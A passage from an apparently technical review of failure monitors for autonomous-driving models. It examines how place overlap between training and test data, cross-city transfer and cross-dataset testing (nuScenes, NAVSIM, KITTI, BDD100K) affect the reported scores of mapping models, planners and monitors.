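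The monitor with the lowest AUROC also has the lowest miss rate because of where its threshold is set. For a miss rate *m* and a false-alarm rate *f*, the AUROC is at least (1 − *m*)(1 − *f*), which gave the minimum of 0.64 in the example of 100 frames. With an AUROC of 0.72 and a miss rate of 3 per cent, the false-alarm rate must be at least 26 per cent. It is probably much higher, since only a very oddly shaped ROC curve would reach that limit.

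The same inequality indicates how common failures were. On KITTI with DETR, a simpler monitor that used only the last layer missed 6 per cent of failures and had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.95, so its precision was 96 per cent. Its AUROC was 0.89, and these three figures are consistent only if about 60 per cent or more of the test frames were failures. Keser and Knoll describe DETR as making few errors on KITTI, which is hard to reconcile with their own numbers unless they computed F1 differently. If 60 per cent is right, Layer Feature Attention would raise an alarm on nearly half of all frames, and a car could not brake or hand over control each time. Missing a distant car counts as a failure here, just as missing a pedestrian directly in front of the bumper does.

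With Faster R-CNN, the attention network gave half of its weight to the second layer on KITTI, but two thirds to the third layer on BDD100K. A monitor trained on KITTI may therefore rely on features that are less useful in a new place. This is weak evidence, because giving all the layers equal weight lowered the AUROC on KITTI only from 0.84 to 0.82.

### Does a monitor need to see inside the model?

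Advani and colleagues took more care to keep related frames together. When they fitted their monitors, they kept all frames from one scene or recording on the same side of each internal split. They chose thresholds using only training data, and scored each monitor on the official validation set only after it was final. They resampled whole scenes or recordings to compute confidence intervals, which accounts for the design effect.

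The study tested whether a failure predictor benefits from the monitored model's internal features or needs only its outputs. For LaneSegNet, a lane-mapping network, the monitor with access to internal features used 576 numbers derived from the network's camera features and its top-down view of the road. The output-only monitor used 167 numbers computed from the predicted lanes, such as their confidence, length and curvature, and how closely pairs of lanes duplicate each other.

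The second monitored model was VAD, a network that uses camera images to plan the car's path for the next three seconds. The internal features were the 512 numbers that VAD uses for planning. The alternative was 24 numbers describing the navigation command (such as "turn left"), the car's motion and the six points of the planned path.

| Failure | AUROC, internal features | AUROC, outputs (for VAD, also vehicle state) | AUROC, both |
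|---|---|---|---|
| LaneSegNet: lanes more than 0.5 m off on average | 0.780 | 0.825 | 0.811 |
| VAD: path more than 2 m from the human driver's on average | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| VAD: path within 1 m of another road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | not given |
| VAD: path touches the road boundary | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

Adding internal features to the outputs brought no measurable gain. For LaneSegNet, the AUROC changed by −0.014 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.035 to 0.008).

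The comparison for VAD's distance from the human path is somewhat circular, because a monitor that receives the planned path already has one of the two paths that define the error. Advani and colleagues therefore added the last two rows, which cover whether a path comes too close to a pedestrian or touches the kerb. Both depend on where the pedestrian and the kerb are, which the output-only monitor isn't given. It still did as well as the monitor with internal access, or better.

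They also tested OOD detectors on the same frames. For VAD, detectors fitted to the camera features and to the top-down features predicted collisions or paths more than 2 m off with AUROCs of 0.500 and 0.526, close to guessing. A failure predictor trained on the planning features reached 0.844 for the same failures. The OOD detectors did better for LaneSegNet, with AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.73. So even within one dataset, unfamiliar features can range from useless to moderately useful as a sign of error.

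A monitor can also score well by learning a simple rule. Advani and colleagues tried to predict when VAD's path would end up pointing more than 10 degrees away from the human driver's. Their monitors reached AUROCs above 0.9, but the navigation command alone gave 0.795, because such errors are rare on straight roads and common in turns. Among sharply curved paths, every monitor was close to chance, so they had mostly learned to tell turns from straight driving. The overall AUROC of such a monitor depends on how many turns a city has, so it could change in a new city even if the monitor treated each turn exactly as before.

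Tests like these can show that some of a model's errors are predictable from information the car has while driving, and they can compare monitors fairly on the same frames. The result of Advani and colleagues may be stronger than it looks, because the model's internal features probably contain more clues about which street the car is on than 24 numbers about the car's motion do. If shared streets helped any monitor, they should have helped the one with access to those features, but it did not outperform the monitor that used motion.

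The scores for VAD's monitors are much weaker evidence of how they would perform in a new city, because the nuScenes validation set used for scoring contains many streets from the training set.

### Maps of streets the model has seen

Mapping researchers noticed this problem first. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *StreamMapNet*, found that more than 84 per cent of the validation locations in nuScenes also occur in its training set. For Argoverse 2, the figure was 54 per cent. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* instead measured the share of validation frames within 5 m of a training frame, and reported 79 per cent for nuScenes and 45 per cent for Argoverse 2.

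The standard nuScenes split was meant for object detection. Yuan and colleagues accept that overlap may do little harm there, because the cars and people change from one drive to the next. But lane markings stay the same, so a mapping model can simply reproduce the map it learned for a street.

To measure the effect, *Localization Is All You Evaluate* retrained several mapping models on splits whose training and test places don't overlap. The scores below are for one of these models, MapTRv2, using only cameras. They are mean average precision from 0 to 100, and a predicted line counts as correct if it lies close enough to the true one.

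| Dataset | Official split | Place-disjoint split | City-wise folds (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 72.7 | 26.2 | 21.4 |
| Argoverse 2 | 65.3 | 55.2 | 45.5 |

On nuScenes, nearly all of the loss appears when the test streets are new but in the same city. Its city-wise folds partly reuse Singapore, so they may understate the effect of a new city. On Argoverse 2, which covers a larger area, the loss is about 10 points on new streets and about 10 more in new cities. A holdout score can thus overstate performance on new streets several times more on one dataset than on another of the same kind.

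Each score in the table comes from a different test set, so some of the drop could reflect harder streets, but two observations suggest that much of it comes from models memorising streets. Training on four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives raised MapTRv2's validation score by up to 24.9 points on the official split, but by at most 0.7 points on the place-disjoint one. The extra frames showed the same streets from slightly different positions, which helps a model recognise those streets but does little else. Another model, MapTR, correctly drew road edges and lane dividers that trucks and barriers hid from every camera. It had no earlier frames, so it could hardly have inferred their positions from the camera images.

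The ranking of the mapping models stayed largely the same on the new splits, so holdout scores still have some value for choosing between methods. The benefits of smaller design decisions carried over less well. Training MapTRv2 to estimate depth as a side task had seemed clearly helpful on the official nuScenes split, but it helped only slightly on the place-disjoint split.

Mapping research has begun to use splits that keep training and test places apart. *MapLightning* (2026) uses the place-disjoint nuScenes split by default and reports that the earlier split used by Yuan and colleagues still leaves an overlap of 2.1 per cent. *D2HDMap* (2026) also trains and tests on a split meant to prevent this leakage. The first version of Argoverse was already split by geography, and the official Cityscapes split assigns whole cities to training, validation or test. A monitor trained on the Cityscapes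 training cities is therefore already validated and tested on new ones.

### Planners that remember the road

It is unclear whether remembering a street would help a planner, since it outputs a path rather than a map. Poh, Rösch and Stiller tested this in *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026) using NAVSIMv1, the first version of the NAVSIM benchmark. The planner receives sensor data from one recorded moment and plans the next four seconds. A simulation then plays out the plan while the other vehicles move as they did in the recording. The score, from 0 to 100, combines progress, comfort and time to collision, and drops to zero if the car leaves the road.

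In the official split, 89.6 per cent of test scenes lie within 4 m of a training scene. Poh and colleagues made a place-disjoint split that reduces this to 0.2 per cent while keeping all four of the benchmark's cities in both the training and test data. They then trained two versions of each planner, one on each split's training set.

When each version was scored on its own test set, the place-disjoint versions of the three planners with sensors lost only 0.3 to 2.1 points, and Ego-MLP, a planner without sensors, gained 2.3. Ego-MLP receives only the car's own motion as input, so it can't recognise a street, and its gain suggests that the new test set was easier. Poh and colleagues therefore compared both versions on the same 7,941 scenes, none of which had been used to train either version. For many of these scenes, the official version had been trained on another drive along the same street,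 but the place-disjoint version had not.

| Planner | Sensors | Score, official training set | Score, place-disjoint training set | Loss | Loss where a training drive had passed | Loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | Cameras, lidar | 87.5 | 81.4 | 6.1 | 6.9 | 0.7 |
| Latent TransFuser | Cameras | 81.0 | 77.2 | 3.8 | 5.0 | −2.8 |
| DrivoR | Cameras | 93.2 | 89.7 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
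| Ego-MLP | None | 64.3 | 62.8 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

Ego-MLP's 1.5-point drop is a rough estimate of how much the change of training set lowers scores, apart from any effect of memory. On that estimate, recognising the street would add roughly 2 to 5 points to the scores of the other three.

The last two columns, the most convincing part of the study, separate the 6,769 scenes where a drive in the official training set had passed within 5 m in the same direction from the 1,172 where none had. The advantage of the official training set is almost entirely limited to the streets it contains. On other streets, the place-disjoint versions of DiffusionDrive and DrivoR did about as well as the versions trained on the official set, and the place-disjoint version of Latent TransFuser did better. That last difference disappears when about ten drives of one vehicle in Singapore are excluded.

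Having seen the street on another drive raised DiffusionDrive's score by around 7 points, about as much as having trained on the test scene itself. Poh and colleagues trained DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser three times on each split, and the drop in score appeared in every pairing of runs. DrivoR's figures come from a single run per split.

Most of the loss came from plans that failed completely, often because the car left the road. The share of scenes with a score of zero rose from 5.4 to 10.6 per cent for DiffusionDrive and from 2.7 to 5.5 per cent for DrivoR. On the remaining scenes, no planner lost more than 1.4 points.

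DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser also predict a map, which gives direct evidence of what they remember. About 65 per cent of the mapped area is out of the cameras' sight, yet the official version of DiffusionDrive predicted the road there almost as accurately as in the visible part. The overlap between predicted and true road, where 1 is perfect, was 0.65 in the hidden part and 0.66 in the visible part. For the place-disjoint version, the values were 0.48 and 0.54. Learning to predict maps does not cause the planners to memorise, because without that training the loss stayed the same for DiffusionDrive and grew for Latent TransFuser.

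### The dispute over Pittsburgh

Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, had reached the opposite conclusion about memorised streets. They first replaced DrivoR's camera input with stored features from earlier drives past the same spot. DrivoR then scored 91.1 on NAVSIMv1, against 93.7 with cameras and 72.9 with neither cameras nor stored features. The stored features gave the planner the layout of the street but no information about current traffic, and it still lost less than 3 points.

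That result shows how well a planner can drive when it knows the street, but not whether an ordinary planner stores such knowledge in its weights. The camera images also show the street layout at test time, so a planner may not need to remember it. To test for memorisation, Löwens and colleagues removed all Pittsburgh scenes from DrivoR's training data and tested the planner in Pittsburgh. Its score rose from 39.0 to 42.7. They repeated the test on Bench2Drive, a benchmark in the CARLA simulator, by withholding two of its towns, and the driving score barely changed, from 61.0 to 61.2. They concluded that memorised geography was unlikely to explain the high scores.

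Poh and colleagues repeated the Pittsburgh experiment with DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser. Both planners lost about 11 points on the Pittsburgh scenes of NAVSIMv1 when their training data contained no Pittsburgh scenes. They lost less than one point in the other cities, so the smaller training set was not the main cause of the drop in Pittsburgh. Ego-MLP lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh.

Löwens and colleagues used NAVSIMv2, whose second stage uses artificial images. Software reconstructs the scene from the recording and renders it from positions the car never occupied. Poh and colleagues used only recorded images, and argue that these are where a planner benefits from having seen the place before. They also tested the recorded first stage of NAVSIMv2, where the losses in Pittsburgh were even larger, at 19 and 16 points on that benchmark's own scale. They did not run the second stage,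 and say the effect there remains open.

Poh and colleagues also didn't repeat the Pittsburgh experiment with DrivoR, the planner that Löwens and colleagues had used. DrivoR did lose points on their place-disjoint split, including 9.1 points at the places in Pittsburgh that a training drive had passed. It is therefore probably not immune to the effect, but this doesn't explain why its score rose in the original experiment. The training sets may also have differed. Löwens and colleagues report that removing Pittsburgh reduced their training data by about a fifth, while Poh and colleagues lost only 9 per cent.

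The rise from 39.0 to 42.7 may be due to chance. The recorded Pittsburgh scenes in this part of NAVSIMv2 come from only 19 drives, and Poh and colleagues give a 95 per cent interval of 12 to 29 points for DiffusionDrive's 19-point loss on them. A change of 4 points is small next to that uncertainty. A loss as large as DiffusionDrive's would probably still have shown up, so DrivoR, the rendered images or both must have made some difference. The evidence that planners benefit from familiar streets is strong for recorded scenes, because the benefit appeared in three planners and disappeared where no training drive had passed. For rendered scenes and simulated towns, the only direct test found no such benefit.

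### What shared streets could do to a monitor

All of these place-overlap studies measure driving or mapping models, and none tested a monitor. Neither Keser and Knoll nor Advani and colleagues re-scored their monitors on a place-disjoint split. The effect of place overlap on a monitor could differ from its effect on a planner in size and even in direction.

The most direct effect would be a monitor that recognises particular streets. Suppose an object detector regularly misses cyclists at one junction because a hedge hides them. A failure predictor can learn to raise an alarm whenever it sees that junction, which improves its test score if the junction is also in the test set. That rule is useless in another city, so the holdout score would overstate the protection the monitor gives there, as it did for the mapping models.

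Shared streets also change how often the monitored model fails. DiffusionDrive's complete failures nearly doubled, from 5.4 to 10.6 per cent of scenes, when it had not seen the test streets before. If a monitor had a miss rate and a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent each on both seen and new streets, it would have no transfer gap. The car would still be less safe on new streets, because the share of scenes with a failure and no alarm would nearly double, from 1.1 to 2.1 per cent. The monitor's precision would rise from 19 to 32 per cent over the same change, because failures would be more common.

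Failures on new streets might be easier to recognise, though. In one test scene that Poh and colleagues describe, the place-disjoint versions of DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser both turned too far left and drove off the road. Each model's planned path was also off the road in the map it had predicted, so a monitor that compared the two could have caught the error without knowing the street. If many failures in new places are of this kind, a monitor could score better there than on its holdout.

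Most perception monitors check object detectors. Shared streets should affect detectors less if Yuan and colleagues are right that moving objects make overlap less of a problem, but the effect may not be negligible. Poh and colleagues also retrained SparseDrive, a model that detects objects, draws maps and plans a path, on the place-disjoint nuScenes split. Its detection score fell by about a fifth, from 0.418 to 0.328, while its mapping score fell by 59 per cent. Parked cars and fixed backgrounds could explain part of the fall in detection. But each version of SparseDrive was tested on a different test set, and the NAVSIMv1 results show how misleading such a comparison can be.

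A first check on monitors would take little work, because Advani and colleagues have released failure labels for every frame they used and the place-disjoint nuScenes split is public. Someone could sort the 5,119 validation frames for VAD by their distance from the nearest training frame and compute the monitor's AUROC separately for near and far frames. If the overlap is the same as in the full validation set, only about 1,000 frames would be far from any training frame. These would come from a small number of drives, so only a large difference in AUROC could be distinguished from noise.

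A thorough test would follow the design of Poh and colleagues and score two versions of the monitor on the same frames, one trained on drives through the test streets and one not. Both versions would have to monitor the same model, and that model could not have been trained on those streets. Otherwise a change in the monitor's score could come from the model's training rather than the monitor's.

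## Experiments that withhold a whole city from the driving model

When a driving model fails more often in a new city, a failure predictor with the same miss rate misses more failures, as it does on new streets. The model may also fail in ways the predictor didn't see in training, such as running off a narrow road.

In the Pittsburgh experiments, the planners trained on three other cities. nuScenes covers only Boston and Singapore, so a model tested in an unseen city can train in only one. Such experiments test the driving model, not a monitor, but they indicate how much the monitor's task changes in a new city.

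### Planners trained in one city

In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained the planner SparseDrive on the Boston part of nuScenes, which is 56 per cent of the training set, and tested it in Boston and three districts of Singapore. They measured position error, the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path over the next three seconds, and collision rate, the share of planned paths that hit another road user.

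| Test location | Position error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 m | 0.01% |
| One-North, Singapore | 1.06 m | 0.45% |
| Queenstown, Singapore | 1.08 m | 0.10% |
| Holland Village, Singapore | 1.32 m | 0.51% |

The position error rose by 74 to 116 per cent. A monitor trained to detect paths more than 2 m from the human driver's would probably have more failures to flag in Singapore, although the average error doesn't show how many frames crossed that limit.

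The collision rates are much less reliable, because the nuScenes validation set has only about 6,000 frames. If roughly 3,000 of them are from Boston, a rate of 0.01 per cent is less than one frame, which is possible only because the rate is averaged over three time horizons. In a district with 900 frames, 0.51 per cent would be about five frames. These counts are too small to show that collisions became fifty times as common. The difference between Queenstown and One-North, which have almost the same position error, may also be chance.

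*RoCA* (Yasarla, Han and colleagues, 2025) tests small versions of VAD and SparseDrive by training them on one city and testing them on the other, in both directions. It doesn't report scores for the single-city planners in the cities they were trained on, but it does for planners trained on both cities and tested on the full validation set.

| Planner | Trained and tested in both cities | Boston to Singapore | Singapore to Boston |
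|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 0.91 m, 0.39% | 1.245 m, 0.430% | 1.157 m, 0.224% |
| SparseDrive | 0.65 m, 0.14% | 0.904 m, 0.174% | 1.014 m, 0.241% |

If the two cross-city tests together make up the full validation set, their combined position error must lie between the two separate errors. For SparseDrive, that range is 39 to 56 per cent above the error after training on both cities, and for VAD it is 27 to 37 per cent above. VAD's collision rate shows no clear rise, because its rate after training on both cities, 0.39, lies between the two cross-city rates, 0.224 and 0.430. Part of the increase in position error must come from training on about half as much data.

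Both studies tested a Boston-trained SparseDrive in Singapore, but its error was 0.904 m in one and at least 1.06 m in the other. Different scoring rules may explain the gap. In the study by Fang, Cui and colleagues, SparseDrive's error on ordinary nuScenes images is about 0.6 m under one rule and 1.13 m under another. It is therefore safer to compare results within a study than between studies.

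### Detection and segmentation

*CityGen* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CityTransfer-Bench, which trains models on the Singapore part of nuScenes and tests them on data from Boston. The models are an object detector, a segmentation network that labels each part of a top-down view of the scene, and the planner UniAD. One version of the test adds artificial images of Boston to the training data.

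| Measure in Boston | Trained on both cities | Trained on Singapore | Singapore plus artificial Boston images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, mean average precision | 16.45 | 10.18 | 13.06 |
| Segmentation, overlap with the true map | 76.01 | 43.47 | 50.84 |
| Planning, position error | 0.871 m | 1.045 m | 0.984 m |
| Planning, collision rate | 0.373% | 0.442% | 0.350% |

Without Boston data, the detector lost 38 per cent of its score and the segmentation network lost 43 per cent, while the planner's position error rose by 20 per cent. A monitor for the detector may therefore face a larger change in failures than one for the planner, though the three measures aren't strictly comparable.

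These losses probably overstate the effect of a new city. The models trained on both cities had 28,130 training samples, against 12,435 for the Singapore-only models, and they had trained in Boston, possibly on the same streets used in the test. MapTRv2 lost most of its nuScenes score on new streets within the same cities, so much of the segmentation loss could also come from new streets rather than a new city. The detector is also weak. It scored 16.45 after training on both cities, while SparseDrive scored 41.8 on the official split, so a better detector might lose a different share of its score.

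### What differs between the two cities

The Boston and Singapore data share cameras and labelling rules, so the losses could come from differences in road layout, driving side, the look of streets and people, weather or driving habits. Separating these causes takes further experiments.

*CityGen* uses artificial images to partly test the effect of a city's appearance. An image generator takes the lane lines and object positions from a labelled Singapore scene and creates a new picture around them. To make the picture look like Boston, the generator also uses text descriptions that a second model produces from unlabelled Boston images. The Singapore labels remain valid because the lanes and cars stay in the same place.

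Qian and colleagues repeated the process with descriptions of Singapore. Detection in Boston then scored 11.24 instead of 13.06, and segmentation scored 46.12 instead of 50.84. The layouts were the same, so Boston's appearance accounted for 1.8 of the 6.3 points lost in detection and 4.7 of the 32.5 points lost in segmentation. The full effect of appearance could be larger, because generated pictures only approximate the real city.

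Pedestrians also look different from city to city. *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues, 2026) compared pictures of pedestrians from Singapore's Queenstown and Boston's Seaport district. One model proposed descriptions of the differences, and another scored how well each description separated the two sets. Five of the top eight descriptions concerned construction workers or building sites, which were more common in Queenstown. Another was that people in Queenstown wore T-shirts. The differences were slight, and the three lowest-ranked descriptions had AUROCs of 0.541 to 0.547. The study did not test whether a detector misses more construction workers after moving from Boston, but the method could help identify which errors to look for.

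**Weather and light.** Neither CityTransfer-Bench nor the cross-city planner tests separate the effect of weather from that of place. Researchers can isolate the effect of weather on images by adding artificial weather to the same recordings. When Fang, Cui and colleagues added heavy snow to the images given to a SparseDrive model trained on both cities, its position error rose from about 0.63 m to 0.85 m and its collision rate from about 0.08 to 0.49 per cent. The position error rose less than it did for the Boston-trained planner in Singapore, but the collision rate reached a similar level. Artificial snow changes only the images, so it leaves out slippery roads and how other drivers respond to them.

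Cars keep right in Boston and left in Singapore. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) isolated this difference in a simulator built from nuPlan, a collection of recorded drives. Their driving policy receives the map and the exact positions of nearby vehicles instead of camera images, so appearance and weather can't affect it. They trained one policy per city on 3,200 scenes and tested it on 800 others. A vehicle succeeds if it gets within 2 m of its goal in nine seconds.

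| Policy trained in | Boston | Mirrored Boston | Singapore | Mirrored Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 55.8% | not given | 42.3% | 44.0% |
| Singapore | 36.7% | 38.2% | 55.5% | not given |

Mirroring the map, which lets a policy trained elsewhere drive on its usual side, recovered only 1.7 points of a 13-point loss in success rate in Singapore and 1.5 points of a 19-point loss in Boston. With 800 scenes, each success rate has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the benefit could be zero or a few points, but driving side can hardly explain most of the loss. It does cause some crashes, such as one in a test scene where a policy from Singapore drifted into the oncoming lane in Boston and hit another vehicle head-on.

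**Road layout and traffic.** The remaining loss probably comes mainly from road layout and from vehicles' starting points and destinations. Wang and colleagues describe Boston policies that ran off Singapore's narrower lanes. Local driving habits can't explain the loss in these tests, because the same policy controlled every moving vehicle. The tests therefore can't measure how much such habits matter on a real road, and none of these studies tested their effect.

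### A change in the kind of failure

The simulator study also breaks down the failures of each visiting policy.

| Type of failure, share of all tests | Boston to Singapore | Singapore to Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Left the road, no collision | 33.3% | 18.8% |
| Collision, stayed on the road | 1.2% | 3.1% |
| Both | 2.7% | 8.1% |
| Ran out of time | 20.5% | 33.3% |
| All failures | 57.7% | 63.3% |

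If a monitor caught 90 per cent of failures in which the vehicle leaves the road and half of the others, it would miss 25 per cent of the Boston policy's failures in Singapore and 33 per cent of the Singapore policy's failures in Boston. As in the day-and-night example, only the mix of failures would differ. Researchers who report a transfer gap should therefore also report miss rates for each kind of failure.

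### Which direction is harder

In the simulator, transfer from Singapore to Boston was harder than the reverse. In Boston, the Singapore-trained policy's success rate was 19 points below the Boston-trained policy's, while the corresponding gap in Singapore was 13 points. The 6-point difference is not much larger than its sampling error. Also, all the Singapore scenes in nuPlan come from One-North, so the Singapore policy was trained on a single district.

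Among the camera-based planners tested by Yasarla and colleagues, VAD's position error was larger in Singapore, while SparseDrive's was larger in Boston. Without home-city scores, we can't tell whether a larger error reflects a harder transfer or just a harder city. A monitor tested in only one direction could also have a very different transfer gap in the other.

### How much adaptation recovers

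Companies can adapt a driving model before launching it in a new city, which should reduce the number of failures the monitor has to detect. Yasarla and colleagues tested adaptation with several amounts of data from the new city. Ordinary fine-tuning continues training on the paths that human drivers took there. Their method, RoCA, stores typical driving situations with suitable paths and uses those paths to guide the planner. It can therefore adapt with or without human paths from the new city. These are the results for SparseDrive.

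| Data from the new city | Singapore to Boston | Boston to Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.014 m, 0.241% | 0.904 m, 0.174% |
| 5% of frames, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.767 m, 0.215% | 0.891 m, 0.198% |
| 15% of frames, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.711 m, 0.175% | 0.823 m, 0.185% |
| All frames, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.671 m, 0.122% | 0.544 m, 0.114% |
| Images without human paths, RoCA | 0.688 m, 0.115% | 0.711 m, 0.132% |
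| All frames, RoCA | 0.511 m, 0.104% | 0.492 m, 0.096% |

Fine-tuning on a small random sample of the Boston frames gave 72 per cent of the reduction in position error that fine-tuning on all of them gave. In Singapore, the same fraction of frames gave only 4 per cent of the full reduction, and the collision rate did not fall. Ordinary fine-tuning helped VAD much less. Even with all the frames, its position error fell by only about 0.05 m in each direction.

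The artificial images in *CityGen* need only unlabelled pictures of the new city. They closed 46 per cent of the gap in detection, 23 per cent in segmentation and 35 per cent in position error for planning. The collision rate fell below that of the planner trained on both cities. But it fell further, to 0.333 per cent, when Qian and colleagues halved the labelled Singapore data, so these small differences are probably noise.

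Wang and colleagues adapted the Boston policy to Singapore without images or human paths from the new city. They let copies of the policy practise together on Singapore's map, with realistic speeds and traffic density, and the success rate rose from 42 per cent to between 87 and 94 per cent. A policy trained on human driving in Singapore reached only 55 per cent, so much of the gain came from practice itself. Practice on Boston's map helped less, which suggests that the Singapore map mattered too. Because the policy receives exact vehicle positions, this method does not help a detector that misses pedestrians.

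Test-time adaptation changes the model while it drives. The method of Fang, Cui and colleagues adjusts about 7,700 of SparseDrive's 86 million parameters to make detections more confident and bring plans closer to the path the car actually took. In the three Singapore districts, it removed 10 to 36 per cent of the increase in position error. A human was driving in these recordings, so the plans were compared with a human's path. If the planner were steering, its plans would partly be compared with their own results. The method also improved results in CARLA, where the planner does steer, but those tests used noisy images rather than a new city.

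All these methods change the monitored model, which can cause concept shift for a failure predictor trained on the old version. Test-time adaptation also pushes detection confidences towards certainty, whether or not the detections are correct. A monitor that treats low confidence as a sign of failure could then miss errors it would have caught before adaptation.

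## Failure predictors tested on a second driving dataset

A few studies have tested how well a failure predictor works in a new city by training it on one driving dataset and scoring it on another. Most use KITTI, recorded around Karlsruhe in Germany, and BDD100K, recorded in several parts of the United States. The two datasets also differ in cameras and labelling rules.

### From KITTI to BDD100K and back

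Rahman and colleagues' monitor uses the mean, maximum and standard deviation of each grid in the detector's last backbone layer. They trained it on each dataset in turn and tested it on both, using Faster R-CNN detectors with 18-layer and 50-layer backbones (ResNet-18 and ResNet-50). They split each dataset at random and counted a frame as a failure if its mean average precision (mAP) fell below a set limit.

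| Backbone | Trained on | Tested on | Detector's mAP | Monitor's AUROC | Monitor's AUPRC | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | KITTI | KITTI | 0.292 | 0.902 | 0.781 | 59% |
| ResNet-18 | KITTI | BDD100K | 0.130 | 0.856 | 0.883 | 82% |
| ResNet-18 | BDD100K | BDD100K | 0.331 | 0.820 | 0.633 | 55% |
| ResNet-18 | BDD100K | KITTI | 0.200 | 0.696 | 0.790 | 79% |
| ResNet-50 | KITTI | KITTI | 0.377 | 0.846 | 0.712 | 66% |
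| ResNet-50 | KITTI | BDD100K | 0.182 | 0.825 | 0.833 | 79% |
| ResNet-50 | BDD100K | BDD100K | 0.499 | 0.795 | 0.595 | 52% |
| ResNet-50 | BDD100K | KITTI | 0.259 | 0.587 | 0.822 | 81% |

Every monitor had a lower AUROC on the other dataset than on the one it was trained on. The monitors trained on KITTI lost 0.02 to 0.05, while those trained on BDD100K lost 0.12 to 0.21, even though BDD100K covers more places and more kinds of weather. Near-duplicate frames could have inflated the KITTI holdout scores, but they cannot explain the larger loss from BDD100K, because Rahman and colleagues took only one frame from each BDD100K video.

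The loss also depends on the baseline. The transfer gap compares a monitor's cross-dataset score with its score on the dataset it was trained on. A company deciding whether to label data in a new city would instead want to compare the cross-dataset score with that of a monitor trained on data from that city.

| Backbone | Direction | Loss against the same monitor in its source | Loss against a monitor trained on the target |
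|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | BDD100K to KITTI | 0.124 | 0.206 |
| ResNet-50 | BDD100K to KITTI | 0.208 | 0.259 |
| ResNet-18 | KITTI to BDD100K | 0.046 | −0.036 |
| ResNet-50 | KITTI to BDD100K | 0.021 | −0.030 |

On BDD100K, the monitor trained on KITTI had a higher AUROC than the monitor trained on BDD100K. Rahman and colleagues trained each monitor on the same dataset as its detector and moved the two together, so the monitors were assessing different detectors, and the result doesn't show that KITTI is better training data for work on BDD100K. With ResNet-50, the KITTI-trained detector scored 0.182 on BDD100K, against 0.499 for the detector trained there, and its cruder failures may have been easier to recognise. The AUROC differences of 0.02 to 0.05 are also small enough to be partly chance, and the paper gives no confidence intervals.

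Moving the detector and monitor together is realistic, since a car takes both to the new city. But this kind of test can't show how much of the performance loss comes from the monitor's training. Measuring that would require two differently trained monitors for the same detector, as in the test proposed earlier for shared streets.

### Why other scores rose as AUROC fell

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) rose in every cross-dataset test. For the BDD100K monitor with ResNet-50, it rose from 0.595 to 0.822 even though AUROC fell from 0.795 to 0.587.

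The cause is almost certainly a higher prevalence of failures. Rahman and colleagues also tried features from networks that had never been trained to detect objects in traffic. On KITTI, two such sets of features ranked the failures of the BDD100K-trained ResNet-50 detector no better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.483 and 0.493, but still had AUPRCs of 0.818 and 0.821. A random monitor's AUPRC equals the prevalence, so about 80 per cent of the frames must have been failures, and the monitor's 0.822 was hardly better than guessing. By similar reasoning, the prevalence on BDD100K itself was somewhere between 20 and 45 per cent. The higher prevalence on KITTI also implies that the limit defining a failure stayed the same, because a new percentile limit would have kept the prevalence constant.

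The share of failures caught rose too, which Rahman and colleagues took as a sign that the monitor becomes more useful when the detector gets worse. But a monitor can also catch more failures by raising more alarms, as in the earlier threshold example where all scores rose. Rahman and colleagues don't report false-alarm rates, but their other figures allow an estimate. If the scores of failures and non-failures follow normal distributions with equal spread, the BDD100K monitor with ResNet-50 had a false-alarm rate of about 13 per cent on BDD100K and 72 per cent on KITTI. Without that assumption, the KITTI rate must still be at least 28 per cent, given an AUROC of 0.587 and 81 per cent of failures caught.

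Many failures still raised no alarm, even though a larger share was caught. On KITTI, 80 per cent of frames were failures and 19 per cent of those failures were missed, so about 15 in every 100 frames were failures without an alarm.

For the KITTI monitor with ResNet-18, the same estimate gives a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent on KITTI and 28 per cent on BDD100K. The monitor still ranked frames well on BDD100K, so its main problem was probably the threshold.

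Rahman and colleagues also scored the detector, giving it 1 point for each correct frame, deducting half a point for each incorrect one, and giving nothing when the monitor stopped it from answering. The detector scored higher with the monitor than without it on both datasets. But when 80 per cent of frames are failures, a detector that always answers averages −0.2 points per frame, and a monitor that blocks every frame raises this to zero. A higher score is therefore weak evidence that the monitor can tell good frames from bad ones.

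### Features that work only at home

The three statistics in Rahman and colleagues' monitor performed about equally well on the source dataset but not on the new one. With ResNet-18 on KITTI, a monitor that used only the maximum of each grid had an AUROC of 0.887, and one that used only the mean had 0.876. On BDD100K, the AUROC fell to 0.605 with the maximum but only to 0.831 with the mean. This difference could not have been predicted from the KITTI holdout, where the maximum did slightly better. When the monitor was transferred from BDD100K to KITTI, the choice between the two made almost no difference.

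An even simpler feature, the number of boxes that the detector reported with a confidence above 0.5, gives a more extreme example. Rahman and colleagues expected crowded frames to be the difficult ones, but on KITTI the opposite was true. With ResNet-50 the count had an AUROC of 0.110, so flagging the frames with the fewest boxes would have scored 0.890, better than the full monitor's 0.846. This may be because a single missed object lowers a frame's mAP more when there are few objects. On BDD100K the same rule would have scored 0.503. A failure predictor that learned to count boxes on KITTI would therefore have scored very well on held-out KITTI frames but only about as well as chance on BDD100K.

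### Three datasets at once

In a follow-up, *Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment*, Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2020) trained the detector on one dataset, ran it on a second to collect training data for the monitor, and tested the monitor on a third, Waymo's public collection of driving videos. The monitor therefore learned from mistakes that the detector made on unfamiliar data, which are presumably closer to those it will make in a new city.

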